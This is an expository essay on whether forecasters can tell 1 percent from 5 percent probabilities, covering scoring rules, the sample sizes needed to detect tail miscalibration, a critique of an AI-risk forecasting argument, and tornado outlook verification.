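# Can forecasters tell 1 percent from 5 percent? Calibration and discrimination of probabilities near zero and one

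## What it means for a forecast of 1 percent to be right

A probability forecast gives the chance, from 0 to 100 percent, that an event will happen. Meteorologists publish these forecasts for rain, intelligence analysts make them for coups and border clashes, and traders on betting exchanges produce them as prices. Forecasts are hard to check in the tails of the scale, below about 5 percent and above about 95 percent. Someone who gives an event a 1 percent chance and someone who gives it 5 percent both expect it not to happen, and it nearly always doesn't. But their estimates differ by a factor of five, which is a large difference to an insurer or a dam engineer.

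A single outcome can refute a forecast only if the forecast was exactly 0 or exactly 100 percent. Suppose an analyst says on the first of the month that a prime minister has a 1 percent chance of leaving office by the end of it. If the prime minister stays, the outcome is consistent with the forecast, but it would also be consistent with a forecast of 5 or 20 percent. If the prime minister resigns, the forecast will look foolish but might still have been right, since events with a 1 percent chance happen about once in every hundred tries.

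For this reason meteorologists judge forecasts in sets. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, which has a public guide to the subject, describes a single probability forecast as generally difficult to verify and works with collections of forecasts and outcomes instead. The analyst's 1 percent is then judged together with all the other occasions on which she said 1 percent. Her record on a hundred other resignations and elections is relevant to this prime minister only if his case resembles those, and the record can't show whether it does. Still, a numerical forecast can at least be tested this way. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that "might happen" can mean anything from 10 to 90 percent, depending on context, so no number of outcomes can prove a forecaster who talks that way wrong.

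### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, so about 5 in 100 of the events that a calibrated forecaster gives 5 percent happen. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues, 2023) defines calibration for each value separately. A forecaster's 1 percents and 5 percents must therefore each match the observed frequencies, and an error in one group cannot cancel an error in the other. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that do not. A forecaster can have calibration without discrimination, as the following invented example shows.

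In a hypothetical test, Anna and Ben forecast 200 events. Half have a true chance of 1 percent and half have a true chance of 5 percent, but the forecasters aren't told which are which. (In a real test, nobody would know the true chances, only the outcomes.) Anna says 3 percent for every event. Ben works out each event's true chance and gives that as his forecast.

On average, one event happens among the 100 low-chance questions and five among the 100 high-chance ones. That makes six in 200, or 3 percent, which matches Anna's forecast, so she is perfectly calibrated. Ben is too, because 1 percent of the events he gives a 1 percent chance happen, as do 5 percent of those he gives a 5 percent chance. But Ben gave a higher average probability to the six events that happened (4.3 percent) than to the 194 that did not (3.0 percent), while Anna gave both groups 3 percent.

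To do this, Anna needed to know only the base rate, which is the frequency of an event in a class of similar past cases (the reference class). She didn't need to know anything about the individual questions. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (2026), a paper on judging statistical models, likewise notes that a model that outputs the base rate for every case has good calibration but zero discrimination. So someone whose forecasts near zero come true about as often as they should overall may still be unable to tell 1 percent from 5.

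A forecaster can also discriminate well and be badly calibrated. Suppose Clara sorts the questions exactly as Ben does but says 10 percent where he says 1, and 50 percent where he says 5. Her discrimination equals his because she ranks the questions the same way, but her calibration is very poor. An inspector who can visit only half the sites on a list would do as well with Clara's numbers as with Ben's, while an insurer who used Clara's numbers to set premiums would charge ten times too much.

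Ben's success is also limited. He cannot tell which five of the hundred events he puts at 5 percent will happen. Even with perfect sorting, he never gives any event more than 5 percent, so he considers every event unlikely.

### Reliability diagrams

Analysts usually show calibration with a reliability diagram, which plots stated probability on the horizontal axis against observed frequency on the vertical axis, with one point for each group of forecasts. Points on the diagonal indicate good calibration. A point below the diagonal means the forecaster's probabilities were too high, and a point above it means they were too low. Anna's diagram has one point, at (3%, 3%). Ben's has two, at (1%, 1%) and (5%, 5%), which are only four millimetres apart horizontally on a chart ten centimetres wide.

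Real forecasters use many different values, so analysts usually sort the forecasts into bins first, and for small probabilities the choice of bins can determine the result. The WWRP/WGNE guide gives the example of bins of 0–5 percent, 5–15 percent, 15–25 percent and so on, which combine all forecasts under 5 percent into one point. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, tabulated 85 forecasts of rain in even coarser classes, the lowest running from 0 to 19 percent. If a forecaster says 1 percent and 5 percent equally often, and each comes true 3 percent of the time, a bin that holds both will show an average forecast of 3 percent and an observed frequency of 3 percent, which is on the diagonal. She would appear perfectly calibrated on the diagram, although neither of her numbers is right and the difference between them carries no information about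 which events are more likely.

The choice of bins can also change the middle of a reliability diagram. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, plotted one set of daily rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with nine, ten and eleven equal bins and got three drastically different diagrams. They propose an algorithm that picks the bins from the data, assuming that events do not become rarer as the stated probability rises. This removes the arbitrary choice of bins but does not make up for a shortage of recorded outcomes.

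### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

The Brier score summarizes a forecaster's record in one number. It is the average, over all questions, of the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 5 percent scores (0.05 − 1)² = 0.9025 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and the worst possible score is 1.

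In 1973 Allan Murphy, a pioneer of forecast verification, showed how to split the average into parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability is the calibration error, so smaller is better. Resolution, the usual measure of discrimination in scoring, is how far the observed frequencies in the forecaster's groups lie from the overall frequency. Uncertainty depends only on the events. For the 200 questions, uncertainty is 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0291, which is also Anna's score because her other two terms are zero. The observed frequencies in Ben's two groups are each two percentage points from the overall 3 percent, so his resolution is 0.02² = 0.0004 and his score is 0.0287. Knowing exactly which events have a 1 percent chance and which have a 5 percent chance therefore improves the Brier score by 0.0004.

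Papers report Brier scores on two different scales, so comparing scores requires checking which scale each paper uses. Brier's original formula also counts the squared error on the outcome "no event", so for a yes-or-no question it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double the score on the 0-to-1 scale. On the original scale, the ten rain forecasts in his worked example scored 0.19, compared with 0.42 for forecasting 30 percent every day. Psychologists who study political forecasting have kept the original scale. Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, score a 75 percent forecast of something that happened at 0.125, which would be 0.0625 on the 0-to-1 scale.

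The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. Many statisticians put a minus sign in front, so that lower is again better. A 5 percent forecast then scores −ln 0.05, or about 3.00, if the event happens and −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, if it does not. The score has no upper limit. In a contest on forecasting solar flares, which Dimitriadis and colleagues reanalysed in 2023, the Korean Space Weather Agency had a middling Brier score and an average logarithmic score of infinity. At least one of its forecasts must therefore have been exactly 0 or 100 percent, and wrong.

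Both scores are strictly proper, meaning that a forecaster gets her best expected score only by stating the probability she believes. Someone who believes 1 percent should therefore expect a worse score if she says 5 percent to be safe.

### Four points, or a factor of five

The difference between 1 and 5 percent is four percentage points, the same as between 50 and 54 percent. But over 1,000 questions, going from 1 to 5 percent raises the expected number of events from 10 to 50, while going from 50 to 54 percent raises it from 500 to 540. Whether the difference in points or the ratio matters more depends on how the forecast is used. For someone deciding whether to pay to prevent one loss of a fixed size, four points change the expected loss by the same amount anywhere on the scale. For an insurer, the ratio matters more. An insurer that sets premiums for a 1 percent risk when the true risk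 is 5 percent pays out five times what it collects, compared with 8 percent more than it collects if it sets them for 50 percent and the true risk is 54.

A probability near one for an event is a probability near zero for its opposite. An engineer who is 99 percent sure that a bridge will open on time gives it a 1 percent chance of opening late, and one who is 95 percent sure gives it a 5 percent chance. Asking whether forecasts of 99 percent differ from forecasts of 95 percent is therefore the same as asking whether forecasts of 1 percent differ from forecasts of 5 percent for the opposite outcome.

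Odds make both facts easier to see. The odds of an event are p/(1−p), the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not, and log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds.

| Probability | Expected events in 1,000 questions | Odds | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 1 to 99 | −4.60 |
| 5% | 50 | 1 to 19 | −2.94 |
| 50% | 500 | 1 to 1 | 0 |
| 54% | 540 | 1.17 to 1 | 0.16 |
| 95% | 950 | 19 to 1 | 2.94 |
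| 99% | 990 | 99 to 1 | 4.60 |

On the log-odds scale, 1 and 5 percent are 1.65 apart, about ten times the distance between 50 and 54 percent. Distance on this scale measures the strength of the evidence needed to move from one probability to another. By Bayes' rule, news multiplies the odds by a factor that depends on how much better it fits one outcome than the other. A forecaster needs news that divides the odds by a little over five to go from 5 percent to 1. The same news would take her from 50 percent to about 16, a change few people would make casually.

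### Two opposite errors

A forecaster's probabilities near zero can be too high or too low. Overprediction means giving rare events probabilities higher than their actual frequency, such as 5 percent for events that happen 1 time in 100. Overconfidence at the extremes means giving probabilities too close to 0 or 1, such as 1 percent for events that happen 5 times in 100. When probabilities are near one, the rare outcome is the event not happening, so a forecaster overpredicts it if she says 95 percent for events that happen 99 times in 100.

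The vocabulary in the literature is a little treacherous here. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, a study of betting prices, uses "underconfidence" for prices that sit too near 50 percent, so that unlikely outcomes cost too much. Near zero that is the same thing as overprediction. Le measures it with a line on the log-odds scale:

log-odds of the event = a + b × log-odds of the price

When a is close to zero, a slope b above 1 means that prices are too close to 50 percent, and a slope below 1 means that they are too extreme. If a is zero, events priced at 5 percent would happen 1 percent of the time with a slope of 1.56, and events priced at 1 percent would happen 5 percent of the time with a slope of 0.64.

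Overconfidence and overprediction need opposite corrections, so a reader who knows only that people are "bad at small probabilities" does not know whether to raise or lower a stated 1 percent. One forecaster can also make both errors. If the events she gives 1 percent and the events she gives 5 percent both happen 3 percent of the time, she is failing to discriminate between the two groups. Her 1 percents are too low (overconfident) and her 5 percents are too high (overpredictions), so shifting all her forecasts in the same direction would improve one group and worsen the other.

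### Where the forecasts come from

From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), the research arm of the US intelligence community, ran a forecasting tournament in which five university groups put probabilities on the same questions and competed to be the most accurate. According to *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures*, thousands of forecasters made over a million forecasts on hundreds of questions, most of which resolved within about a year. The Good Judgment Project, a team of researchers and volunteers led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, won in all four years (Mellers, McCoy and colleagues, *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, 2023). Each year the project named the most accurate 2 percent of its volunteers superforecasters and put them in teams of their own. The word now also covers people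 whom later organisers selected in the same way.

The tournament's organisers picked questions on which a reasonable answer lay between 10 and 90 percent, according to AI Impacts, a research group that studied the project's results for lessons about forecasting. The organisers did not set out to ask about rare events, but forecasters could revise their numbers as often as they liked, so many forecasts presumably moved towards 0 or 100 percent as deadlines approached.

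Metaculus is a website where members of the public post probabilities for questions about politics, science and technology. It accepts probabilities from 0.1 to 99.9 percent, so a forecast of 1 percent is ten times the minimum. Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithmic score, without the minus sign. One reason it gives for using the logarithmic score is that it wants to forecast consequential events in the tails.

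In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay one dollar if an event happens and nothing if it does not. Observers read a price of 5 cents as a probability of 5 percent. The two large exchanges are Kalshi, which a US federal commission regulates, and Polymarket, which runs on a blockchain. Kalshi's prices go from 1 to 99 cents in whole cents, and a cent is a big step at the low end. Moving from 1 cent to 2 changes the log-odds by 0.70, while moving from 50 to 51 changes them by 0.04. For this reason Le, who had data on 353 million trades from the two exchanges, left every trade below 5 cents or above 95 out of the calibration estimates.

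## How many outcomes it takes to tell 1 percent from 5 percent

Suppose a forecaster has given 59 events a 1 percent chance each, and none of them has happened. If such events actually happen 5 percent of the time, the chance that none of the 59 would happen is 0.95 to the power of 59, or 4.8 percent. Statisticians conventionally reject a hypothesis if, under it, a result at least as extreme as the observed one would have less than a 5 percent chance. So it takes at least 59 questions without an event to reject a true rate of 5 percent. These numbers come from the binomial formula for independent questions, not from a published study, and the calculations below that name no author are also plain arithmetic.

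This test fails a lot of good forecasters. If every one of the 59 events really had a 1 percent chance, the chance that none would happen is 0.99 to the power of 59, or 55 percent. In the other 45 percent of cases at least one event happens, and the record no longer excludes 5 percent. A longer record can allow for an event or two:

| Questions given 1 percent | Most events allowed | Chance that a perfect forecaster passes |
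|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |
| 153 | 3 | 93% |
| 181 | 4 | 96% |

In every row, a forecaster whose "1 percent" events really happen 5 percent of the time has just under a 5 percent chance of passing. The counts include only questions on which the forecaster said 1 percent. If she says it on one question in ten, she has to answer 1,240 questions to get 124 that count.

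Passing shows that her events happen less than 5 percent of the time, but not that the rate is exactly 1 percent. A true rate of 2 percent or 0.1 percent might have produced the same record. To rule out 1 percent in favour of a lower rate, she needs 299 questions without an event. As a rule of thumb, the number of event-free questions needed to rule out a small rate is three divided by the rate.

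### Comparing her 1 percents with her 5 percents

The tests so far compare one group of forecasts with a fixed number. Establishing discrimination means comparing two groups, which takes more questions because chance affects the counts in both.

Ben knew the true chance of each of the 200 invented events. Suppose his record comes out exactly as expected, with one event occurring among the hundred he put at 1 percent and five among the hundred he put at 5 percent. If the two groups had the same chance, a split at least that uneven would still turn up 21 percent of the time. An analyst would therefore have to report that Ben had not yet shown he could tell the groups apart, although he can do it perfectly.

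Ben needs about 280 questions in each group for an 80 percent chance of finding a statistically significant difference. He would then expect about three events in the 1 percent group and fourteen in the 5 percent group.

### Correlated questions and repeated forecasts

These numbers all depend on the assumption that the outcome of one question gives no information about the outcome of another, which is often false for real questions. Suppose a forecaster gives each of 59 banks a 1 percent chance of failing this year. In the extreme case, the banks can fail only in a financial panic that brings down all of them, so the 59 questions are really one. If the panic has a 5 percent chance, then in 95 cases out of 100 no bank fails and her forecasts look good, although they were five times too low. In the other five cases all 59 banks fail, and her forecasts look worse than the evidence supports.

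Most correlations are weaker than this, and survey statisticians have a standard formula for them. If questions come in groups of m, and the correlation between outcomes within a group is ρ, then n questions carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With 120 questions in twelve groups of ten and a correlation of 0.2, the effective number is 43, which is too few to rule out 5 percent even if nothing happens. The awkward part is that nobody knows ρ in advance, and estimating it for rare events takes a good many rare events. Seismologists have the same trouble. Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021), in *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, warn that their approximate confidence intervals become less reliable as the scores in different map cells become more correlated.

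Repeated forecasts on one question are an extreme case of the same problem. Someone who says 1 percent on each of 100 days about whether a president will resign by December has made 100 forecasts of one outcome. If an analyst treats them as independent, the margin of error will be ten times too narrow. The same is true if 100 people each say 1 percent about that question on the same day. The million-odd forecasts in IARPA's tournament concern only hundreds of questions, so they provide far less evidence for this purpose than a million independent forecasts would. Analysts can allow for this by counting questions instead of forecasts, or by resampling whole questions when they estimate their margins of error.

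### A bias that 178 contracts could not establish

With small samples, analysts are also tempted to report the most striking part of a diagram. *Winning by Peeking* (Zhang and Zhao, 2026), a paper mainly about unfair comparisons between machine-learning tools, includes a side study of 178 resolved Polymarket contracts. Zhang and Zhao sorted the contracts by price into ten bins and compared each bin's prices with how often its contracts paid out. The cheaper contracts tended to pay out less often than their prices implied. This is in the same direction as the favourite–longshot bias, the tendency of betting prices to overstate the chances of unlikely outcomes. Evidence for that bias comes from much larger samples.

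The biggest of the ten gaps was among 33 contracts priced between 20 and 30 cents. About 25 percent of them should have paid out, but only 12 percent did. That gap is 1.7 standard errors, which is suggestive but short of the usual threshold of about 2. Even if all ten bins were perfectly calibrated, testing each at the 5 percent level would produce at least one failure about 40 percent of the time.

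Zhang and Zhao therefore pooled the six bins with prices up to 55 cents, which held 160 contracts. The prices implied 60 payouts, and there were 50. A calibrated market would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, 8.7 percent of the time. Five of the ten bins, including the cheapest, deviated the opposite way. Zhang and Zhao conclude that their 178 contracts are consistent with the bias but too few to establish it, which seems right. If the true bias is as large as it looked, a new study would need about 430 contracts in this price range to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it.

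The sample is even weaker for the tail. The largest of the ten bins held 50 contracts. Even if that had been the lowest-priced bin and none of its contracts had paid out, the result could not have ruled out a true rate of 5 percent.

### What a wrong forecast costs under each score

Scoring rules weigh errors in the tail very differently. If the true chance of an event is p and a forecaster says f, her expected Brier score is worse than a perfect forecaster's by (f − p)². Her expected logarithmic score is worse by

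p × ln(p/f) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)).

These formulas give the following costs per question:

| True chance | Forecast | Cost in Brier score | Cost in logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 50% | 0.0016 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.0016 | 0.025 |
| 5% | 1% | 0.0016 | 0.041 |
| 5% | 0.01% | 0.0025 | 0.262 |
| 5% | 0% | 0.0025 | infinite |

Under the Brier score, forecasting 1 percent when the true probability is 5 percent adds as much to the expected penalty as forecasting 50 percent when it is 54 percent. Under the logarithmic score, the first error adds about thirteen times as much as the second. The logarithmic score also penalises forecasting 1 percent when the truth is 5 percent more than forecasting 5 percent when the truth is 1 percent. As the forecast for a 5 percent risk falls towards zero, the added Brier penalty never exceeds 0.0025, while the added logarithmic penalty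 grows without limit.

Jewson (2004) argues in *The problem with the Brier score* that the ceiling disqualifies the Brier score altogether. In his example, an event has a true chance of 1 in 1,000. One forecaster calls it impossible and another gives it a chance of 1 in 400. The Brier score ranks the first forecast higher because zero is closer to 0.001 than 0.0025 is. Jewson considers the first forecast a failure and the second a reasonable attempt at a very small number. Serafini and colleagues give the general rule that, for any event with a true chance below one half, the Brier score ranks a forecast of zero above every forecast more than twice the true chance.

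This is a defect only if the user of the forecast cares about ratios rather than percentage points, which the Brier score measures. Serafini and colleagues take this more moderate view and recommend the logarithmic score where overconfidence could lead to deaths, as in an earthquake alarm. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), which covers the theory of eliciting and combining forecasts, also recommends it to anyone who cares about the difference between very low and extremely low probabilities.

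The infinite penalty is a nuisance in practice, but capping it makes the score improper for very small probabilities. *AlphaBet* (2026), a paper on training language models to forecast events, considers a logarithmic score with a floor, under which a forecaster who gave less than 0.1 percent to what happened is scored as if she had given it 0.1 percent. Suppose she believes an event has a 0.05 percent chance. If it happens, she gets the same score whether she said 0.05 percent or zero. If it doesn't happen, zero scores slightly better. She therefore does best by saying zero, even though this is the range where organisers most want honesty. Metaculus restricts the forecasts instead of the score. Someone who believes 0.05 percent then does best by entering the minimum of 0.1 percent, which hides how low her estimate was but at least doesn't encourage her to claim certainty.

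### A heavier penalty is not more evidence

The logarithmic score does not need far fewer questions to expose a bad 1 percent forecast, though the table of penalties may suggest that it does. Its penalties are also more erratic, because most of the penalty comes all at once when an event happens.

Suppose one forecaster says 1 percent for every question in a set and another says 5 percent for every question. Serafini and colleagues show that, under both the Brier and logarithmic scoring rules, the outcomes affect the difference between the two scores only through the share of events that happened. Under the Brier score, the 1 percent forecaster wins if less than 3 percent of the events happen. Under the logarithmic score, she wins if less than about 2.5 percent do, because each event lowers her score by 1.61 relative to her rival's and each non-event raises it by 0.041, so she needs 39 non-events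 to make up for one event.

Serafini and colleagues compared two earthquake forecasts for 10,000 map cells, one giving each cell a probability of 1 in 1,000 and the other 1 in 3,000. The first implies ten cells with an earthquake and the second about three. They declared a preference only when a confidence interval for the score difference excluded zero. When the higher forecast was right, they preferred it in 21 percent of cases using the Brier score and 30 percent using the logarithmic score. When the lower forecast was right, they preferred it in 15 percent of cases with either score. Almost all the remaining cases produced no preference, and a preference for the wrong forecast was extremely rare. So even 10,000 outcomes are usually too few to distinguish forecasts that differ by a factor of three when the probabilities are this small.

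Serafini and colleagues also point out that organisers can do this calculation before any outcomes are in, to check whether a tournament has enough questions to show if its participants can tell 1 percent from 5 percent. The number of questions Ben needs to beat his rival Anna, who says 3 percent for everything, is manageable. If they answer the same questions, half with a true chance of 1 percent and half with 5 percent, he needs about 780 for a 95 percent chance of beating her on the Brier score, and about 620 on the logarithmic score.

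### A forecaster who never goes below 1 percent

A much more pessimistic calculation has circulated in the debate about AI risk. It comes from Narayanan and Kapoor's 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They reposted it more than two years later because they thought numerical estimates of AI doom had more influence on policy than ever and no better foundation. The calculation is one part of a wider case against using such estimates, and it can be judged separately from the rest.

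Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters, F and G. The true probabilities of the events are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, and both forecasters know every one of them. F always states the true probability. G does too, except that he never goes below 1 percent, so he says 1 percent for an event with a one-in-a-million chance. F is the better forecaster, but they say each would have to make about a hundred million forecasts for F to have a 95 percent chance of the better logarithmic score, and about a trillion for the same chance of the better Brier score.

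A footnote gives the reasoning. Call G's floor ε, here 0.01.

1. F and G differ only on events with a true chance below ε. Since the chances are evenly spread, these are a fraction ε of all events, or one in a hundred.
2. On those events F's expected advantage is tiny. It is of the order of ε in logarithmic score and ε² in Brier score. (Working it out in full gives ε/4 and ε²/3.)
3. Averaged over all events, the advantage shrinks by another factor of ε, to the order of ε² and ε³.
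4. A forecaster's score varies from question to question with a variance of about 0.1, so the average over N questions has a standard deviation of about √(0.1/N).
5. For F's advantage to stand out, this standard deviation has to be much smaller than the advantage. That requires N of the order of 1/ε⁴ for the logarithmic score and 1/ε⁶ for the Brier score, which are a hundred million and a trillion.

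The algebra is sound as a rough estimate. If anything, it understates the number of events needed with the logarithmic score, which is about two billion when the full constants are included. The problem is in the fourth step. The variance of 0.1 comes almost entirely from questions in the middle of the scale. On an event with a 50 percent chance, F and G both say 50 percent and both get a mediocre score. On an event with a 97 percent chance, they both say 97 percent, and both do badly in the rare case that it fails to happen. This variation obscures the difference between F and G only if they forecast different events, because then one can be luckier than the other. Narayanan and Kapoor do say that the two forecast "two different sets of events", but they don't point out how much their result depends on this.

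If F and G answer the same questions, their scores are identical on 99 questions out of 100 and the luck cancels exactly. All that remains is the variation on events below 1 percent. On each such question the difference between their logarithmic scores has a mean of 0.0025 and a variance of about 0.0025, so F needs roughly

1.645² × 0.0025 / 0.0025² ≈ 1,100

of them for a 95 percent chance of winning. (The 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that leaves 5 percent in one tail of a normal curve.) One question in a hundred is of this kind, so the full set has to contain about 110,000 questions. The same calculation for the Brier score gives about 80,000. Both figures are slightly too low, because a normal curve fits badly when only four to six events are likely to happen, and allowing for this brings them to about 140,000 and 105,000. In round numbers, the need falls to 100,000 questions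 under either score, of which about 1,000 lie below 1 percent. The supposed ten-thousandfold disadvantage of the Brier score disappears as well.

Anna and Ben show the same effect on a smaller scale. They needed about 780 shared questions for Ben to win reliably on the Brier score. If they answered separate sets, they would need about 850,000 questions each. Zhang and Zhao found a milder version in machine learning when they estimated how much a tool gained by picking the best of many models on its own test data. Their theoretical bound was about five times the gain they later measured, partly because all the models were tested on the same cases, so most of the noise cancelled.

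The original assumption has some merit for an open forecasting website, where people choose what to answer and two members may have few questions in common. Comparing their raw average scores is as hopeless there as Narayanan and Kapoor claim. But a tournament can put the same questions to everyone, and it need not spread them evenly over the probability scale. An organiser who wants to detect G's errors can leave out the 99,000 questions on which F and G agree and ask only the other 1,000.

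### How low a record can reach

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if a forecaster systematically overestimates tail risks, the error is "simply empirically undetectable". This is wrong for gross overestimates, which can be detected without a second forecaster for comparison. Suppose a forecaster says 1 percent for events whose true chance is one in a million. After 299 such questions, almost certainly none of the events will have happened, which is enough to reject 1 percent. If the true chance is one in a thousand, 299 questions will be enough to reject it in 74 percent of cases. The hard part is finding 299 independent questions on which the forecaster says 1 percent, which is a lot of work for a tournament but not an unreasonable demand.

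For human judgments about politics or technology, no realistic record can distinguish a probability of one in ten thousand from one in a million, whatever scoring rule is used. A set of 1,000 independent questions will pass without an event 90 percent of the time if the true probability is one in ten thousand, and 99.9 percent of the time if it is one in a million. A record with no events is therefore likely in both cases and doesn't show which forecast is correct. Ruling out one in ten thousand takes about 30,000 independent questions with no event, and ruling out one in a million takes about three million. IARPA's tournament had only hundreds of questions.

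### Tail calibration for forecasts of quantities

Forecasters of rainfall, floods and financial losses have an advantage here because each of their forecasts is a distribution over possible amounts. A forecast for tomorrow's rain, for example, gives the chance of more than 5 millimetres, more than 15 and more than 100. Analysts can therefore check the probabilities of moderately rare amounts, where there are enough cases, and see how the errors change as the amounts become rarer.

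Allen, Koh and colleagues (2025) define this idea formally in *Tail calibration of probabilistic forecasts*, with two requirements. The first concerns occurrence, or how often outcomes exceed a high threshold t. The number of times they do, divided by the sum of the forecast probabilities of exceeding t, must approach 1 as t rises. If 1,000 daily forecasts each gave a 1 percent chance of more than 15 millimetres, the probabilities sum to 10. If 20 days had more than 15 millimetres, the ratio is 2, and the forecasts understated the risk by half.

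The second requirement concerns severity. Given that the rain exceeded t, the amount by which it did so should follow the distribution that the forecast implied. The analyst converts each excess into its rank within that distribution:

z = (F(y) − F(t)) / (1 − F(t))

Here y is the amount that fell and F(y) is the forecast probability of that amount or less. The values of z should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they bunch near 1, the extreme amounts were larger than forecast, even if the number of extreme days matched the forecasts. Allen and colleagues show that neither requirement implies the other.

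They also prove that the usual calibration check for such distributions, which ranks all outcomes instead of only the extreme ones, doesn't guarantee calibrated tails, because errors that cancel over the whole range may not cancel at the top. The tails are guaranteed to be calibrated if outcomes follow each distribution whenever the forecaster issues it, but this stricter standard is difficult to verify from data.

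Scores can miss the problem too. Brehmer and Strokorb (2019), in *Why scoring functions cannot assess tail properties*, prove that no proper score can reliably separate a true distribution from one with the wrong tail. This is because a forecast can mix the true distribution with so little of a much heavier-tailed one that the expected score barely changes. At sufficiently extreme values, the heavier-tailed part still accounts for nearly all the remaining probability. Allen and colleagues add that using several scores at once doesn't solve this.

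The theorem concerns the limit of ever more extreme amounts, and a yes-or-no question has no such limit. It therefore does not show that scores cannot penalize bad small probabilities. Given enough questions, both the Brier and the logarithmic score will separate 1 percent from 5 percent. The remaining difficulty with yes-or-no questions is that few of the events happen. *Distributional Regression with Tabular Foundation Models* (2026), a paper on models that predict whole distributions, makes the same distinction and warns that rare events can require large samples even when a suitable score exists.

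Allen and colleagues tried their method on 81,548 one-day-ahead rainfall forecasts for 112 stations in central Europe in 2017 and 2018. About one past measurement in 200 had exceeded their highest threshold, 15 millimetres, so they could expect roughly 400 cases above it. The raw forecasts came from 51 runs of a weather model, and the probability of exceeding a threshold was the share of runs above it. That probability could not fall between zero and about 2 percent, and the raw forecasts did badly in the tail.

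Comparing two statistical corrections of the raw forecasts was more instructive. One assumed that rainfall follows a logistic curve, and the other used a curve from the theory of extreme values. Both made the forecasts much more reliable overall, and the logistic version's average score was about 1 percent better. But its tail was much too thin, so it understated the risk of heavy rain. The extreme-value version came close to passing at the highest threshold. It fitted the amounts by which rainfall exceeded the threshold well (p = 0.83), but its fit to the number of times this happened was borderline (p = 0.04). These tests assume that all 81,548 cases are independent, but one storm can bring heavy rain to dozens of stations on the same day. The effective sample is therefore smaller, and the borderline result is weaker evidence against the extreme-value forecasts than a p-value of 0.04 would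 normally be.

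## What tournaments and weather forecasts show about small probabilities

Storm forecasters assign small probabilities to hundreds of places at once and know by the next morning what happened there. The Storm Prediction Center, which forecasts severe thunderstorms for the US National Weather Service, publishes a daily map of the chance of a tornado within 25 miles of any point. The map has lines only for 2, 5, 10, 15, 30, 45 and 60 percent, so forecasters can't draw one for 3 or 7 percent.

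### Tornado outlooks

Herman, Nielsen and Schumacher (2018), in *Probabilistic Verification of Storm Prediction Center Convective Outlooks*, compared 2,922 of these maps, one for every day from 2009 to 2016, with the Center's database of storm reports. They laid a grid of points 80 kilometres apart over the contiguous United States and gave each point the value of the innermost line around it, so a point between the 2 and 5 percent lines counted as 2 percent and a point outside all the lines counted as zero. They counted a tornado as having occurred at a point if the database held a tornado report within 40 kilometres of it that day.

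At points marked 5 percent, tornadoes occurred more than 10 percent of the time. Higher forecasts were also too low, but by slightly less. Herman and colleagues describe this bias only for forecasts of 5 percent and above, so the 2 percent forecasts were presumably more accurate. If tornadoes occurred about 2 percent of the time at points marked 2 percent, then points marked 5 percent were at least five times as dangerous, not two and a half times as the map implied. The forecasters would then have been better at ranking places by risk than at estimating the probabilities.

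*A new paradigm for medium-range severe weather forecasts* (2022), which checks the Center's outlooks for four to eight days ahead, uses a more lenient standard. It allows the observed frequency to lie anywhere between a line's own value and the next one up, since a forecaster who expected more would have drawn the higher line. By that standard the longer-range outlooks did well up to day seven, but their lowest step is 15 percent, far above the near-zero probabilities at issue here. The 5 percent tornado forecasts fail even this test, because tornadoes occurred more often than the 10 percent of the next line up.

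The result also depends on how a reader interprets the space between two lines. Herman and colleagues repeated the analysis on a much finer grid and let the probability rise smoothly from one line to the next, so that a point just outside the 5 percent line counted as nearly 5 percent instead of 2. This can raise a point's forecast but never lower it. With this change, the tornado forecasts from the same maps were slightly too high at low probabilities and still slightly too low at high ones. The smoothed forecasts also scored better, which suggests that places near the higher line were at more risk than places near the lower one. Observed frequencies mostly rose toward the higher line, with some exceptions that were more common at low probabilities.

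Herman and colleagues measure skill as the proportion by which a forecast improves on the Brier score of the local base rate for that time of year. The tornado outlooks scored 0.049 on the coarse grid and 0.059 on the fine one. Rare events leave little room for improvement, so even good forecasts can have low scores. Ben, who sorted his 200 invented events perfectly, would score only 0.014 against Anna's constant 3 percent.

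A zero on these maps means only that the forecaster thought the chance was too low to draw a line, and the lowest line is generally many times the base rate. The maps therefore can't show whether the Center's forecasters could tell 1 percent from 0.1 percent. The problem is worse for the strongest tornadoes, because the only line forecasters can draw is 10 percent.

An 80-kilometre grid has about 1,250 points in the contiguous United States, which makes some 3.6 million forecasts over eight years. The effective sample is much smaller because the forecasts are not independent. Herman and colleagues treat points as independent if the 40-kilometre circles around them do not overlap, but one storm system can produce tornadoes in several states in an afternoon. Their margins of error are therefore probably too narrow, and the number of stormy days is a better guide to the sample size than the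 number of points. Even so, a few badly forecast afternoons are unlikely to explain a twofold error at 5 percent over eight years.

### Solar flares after a quiet month

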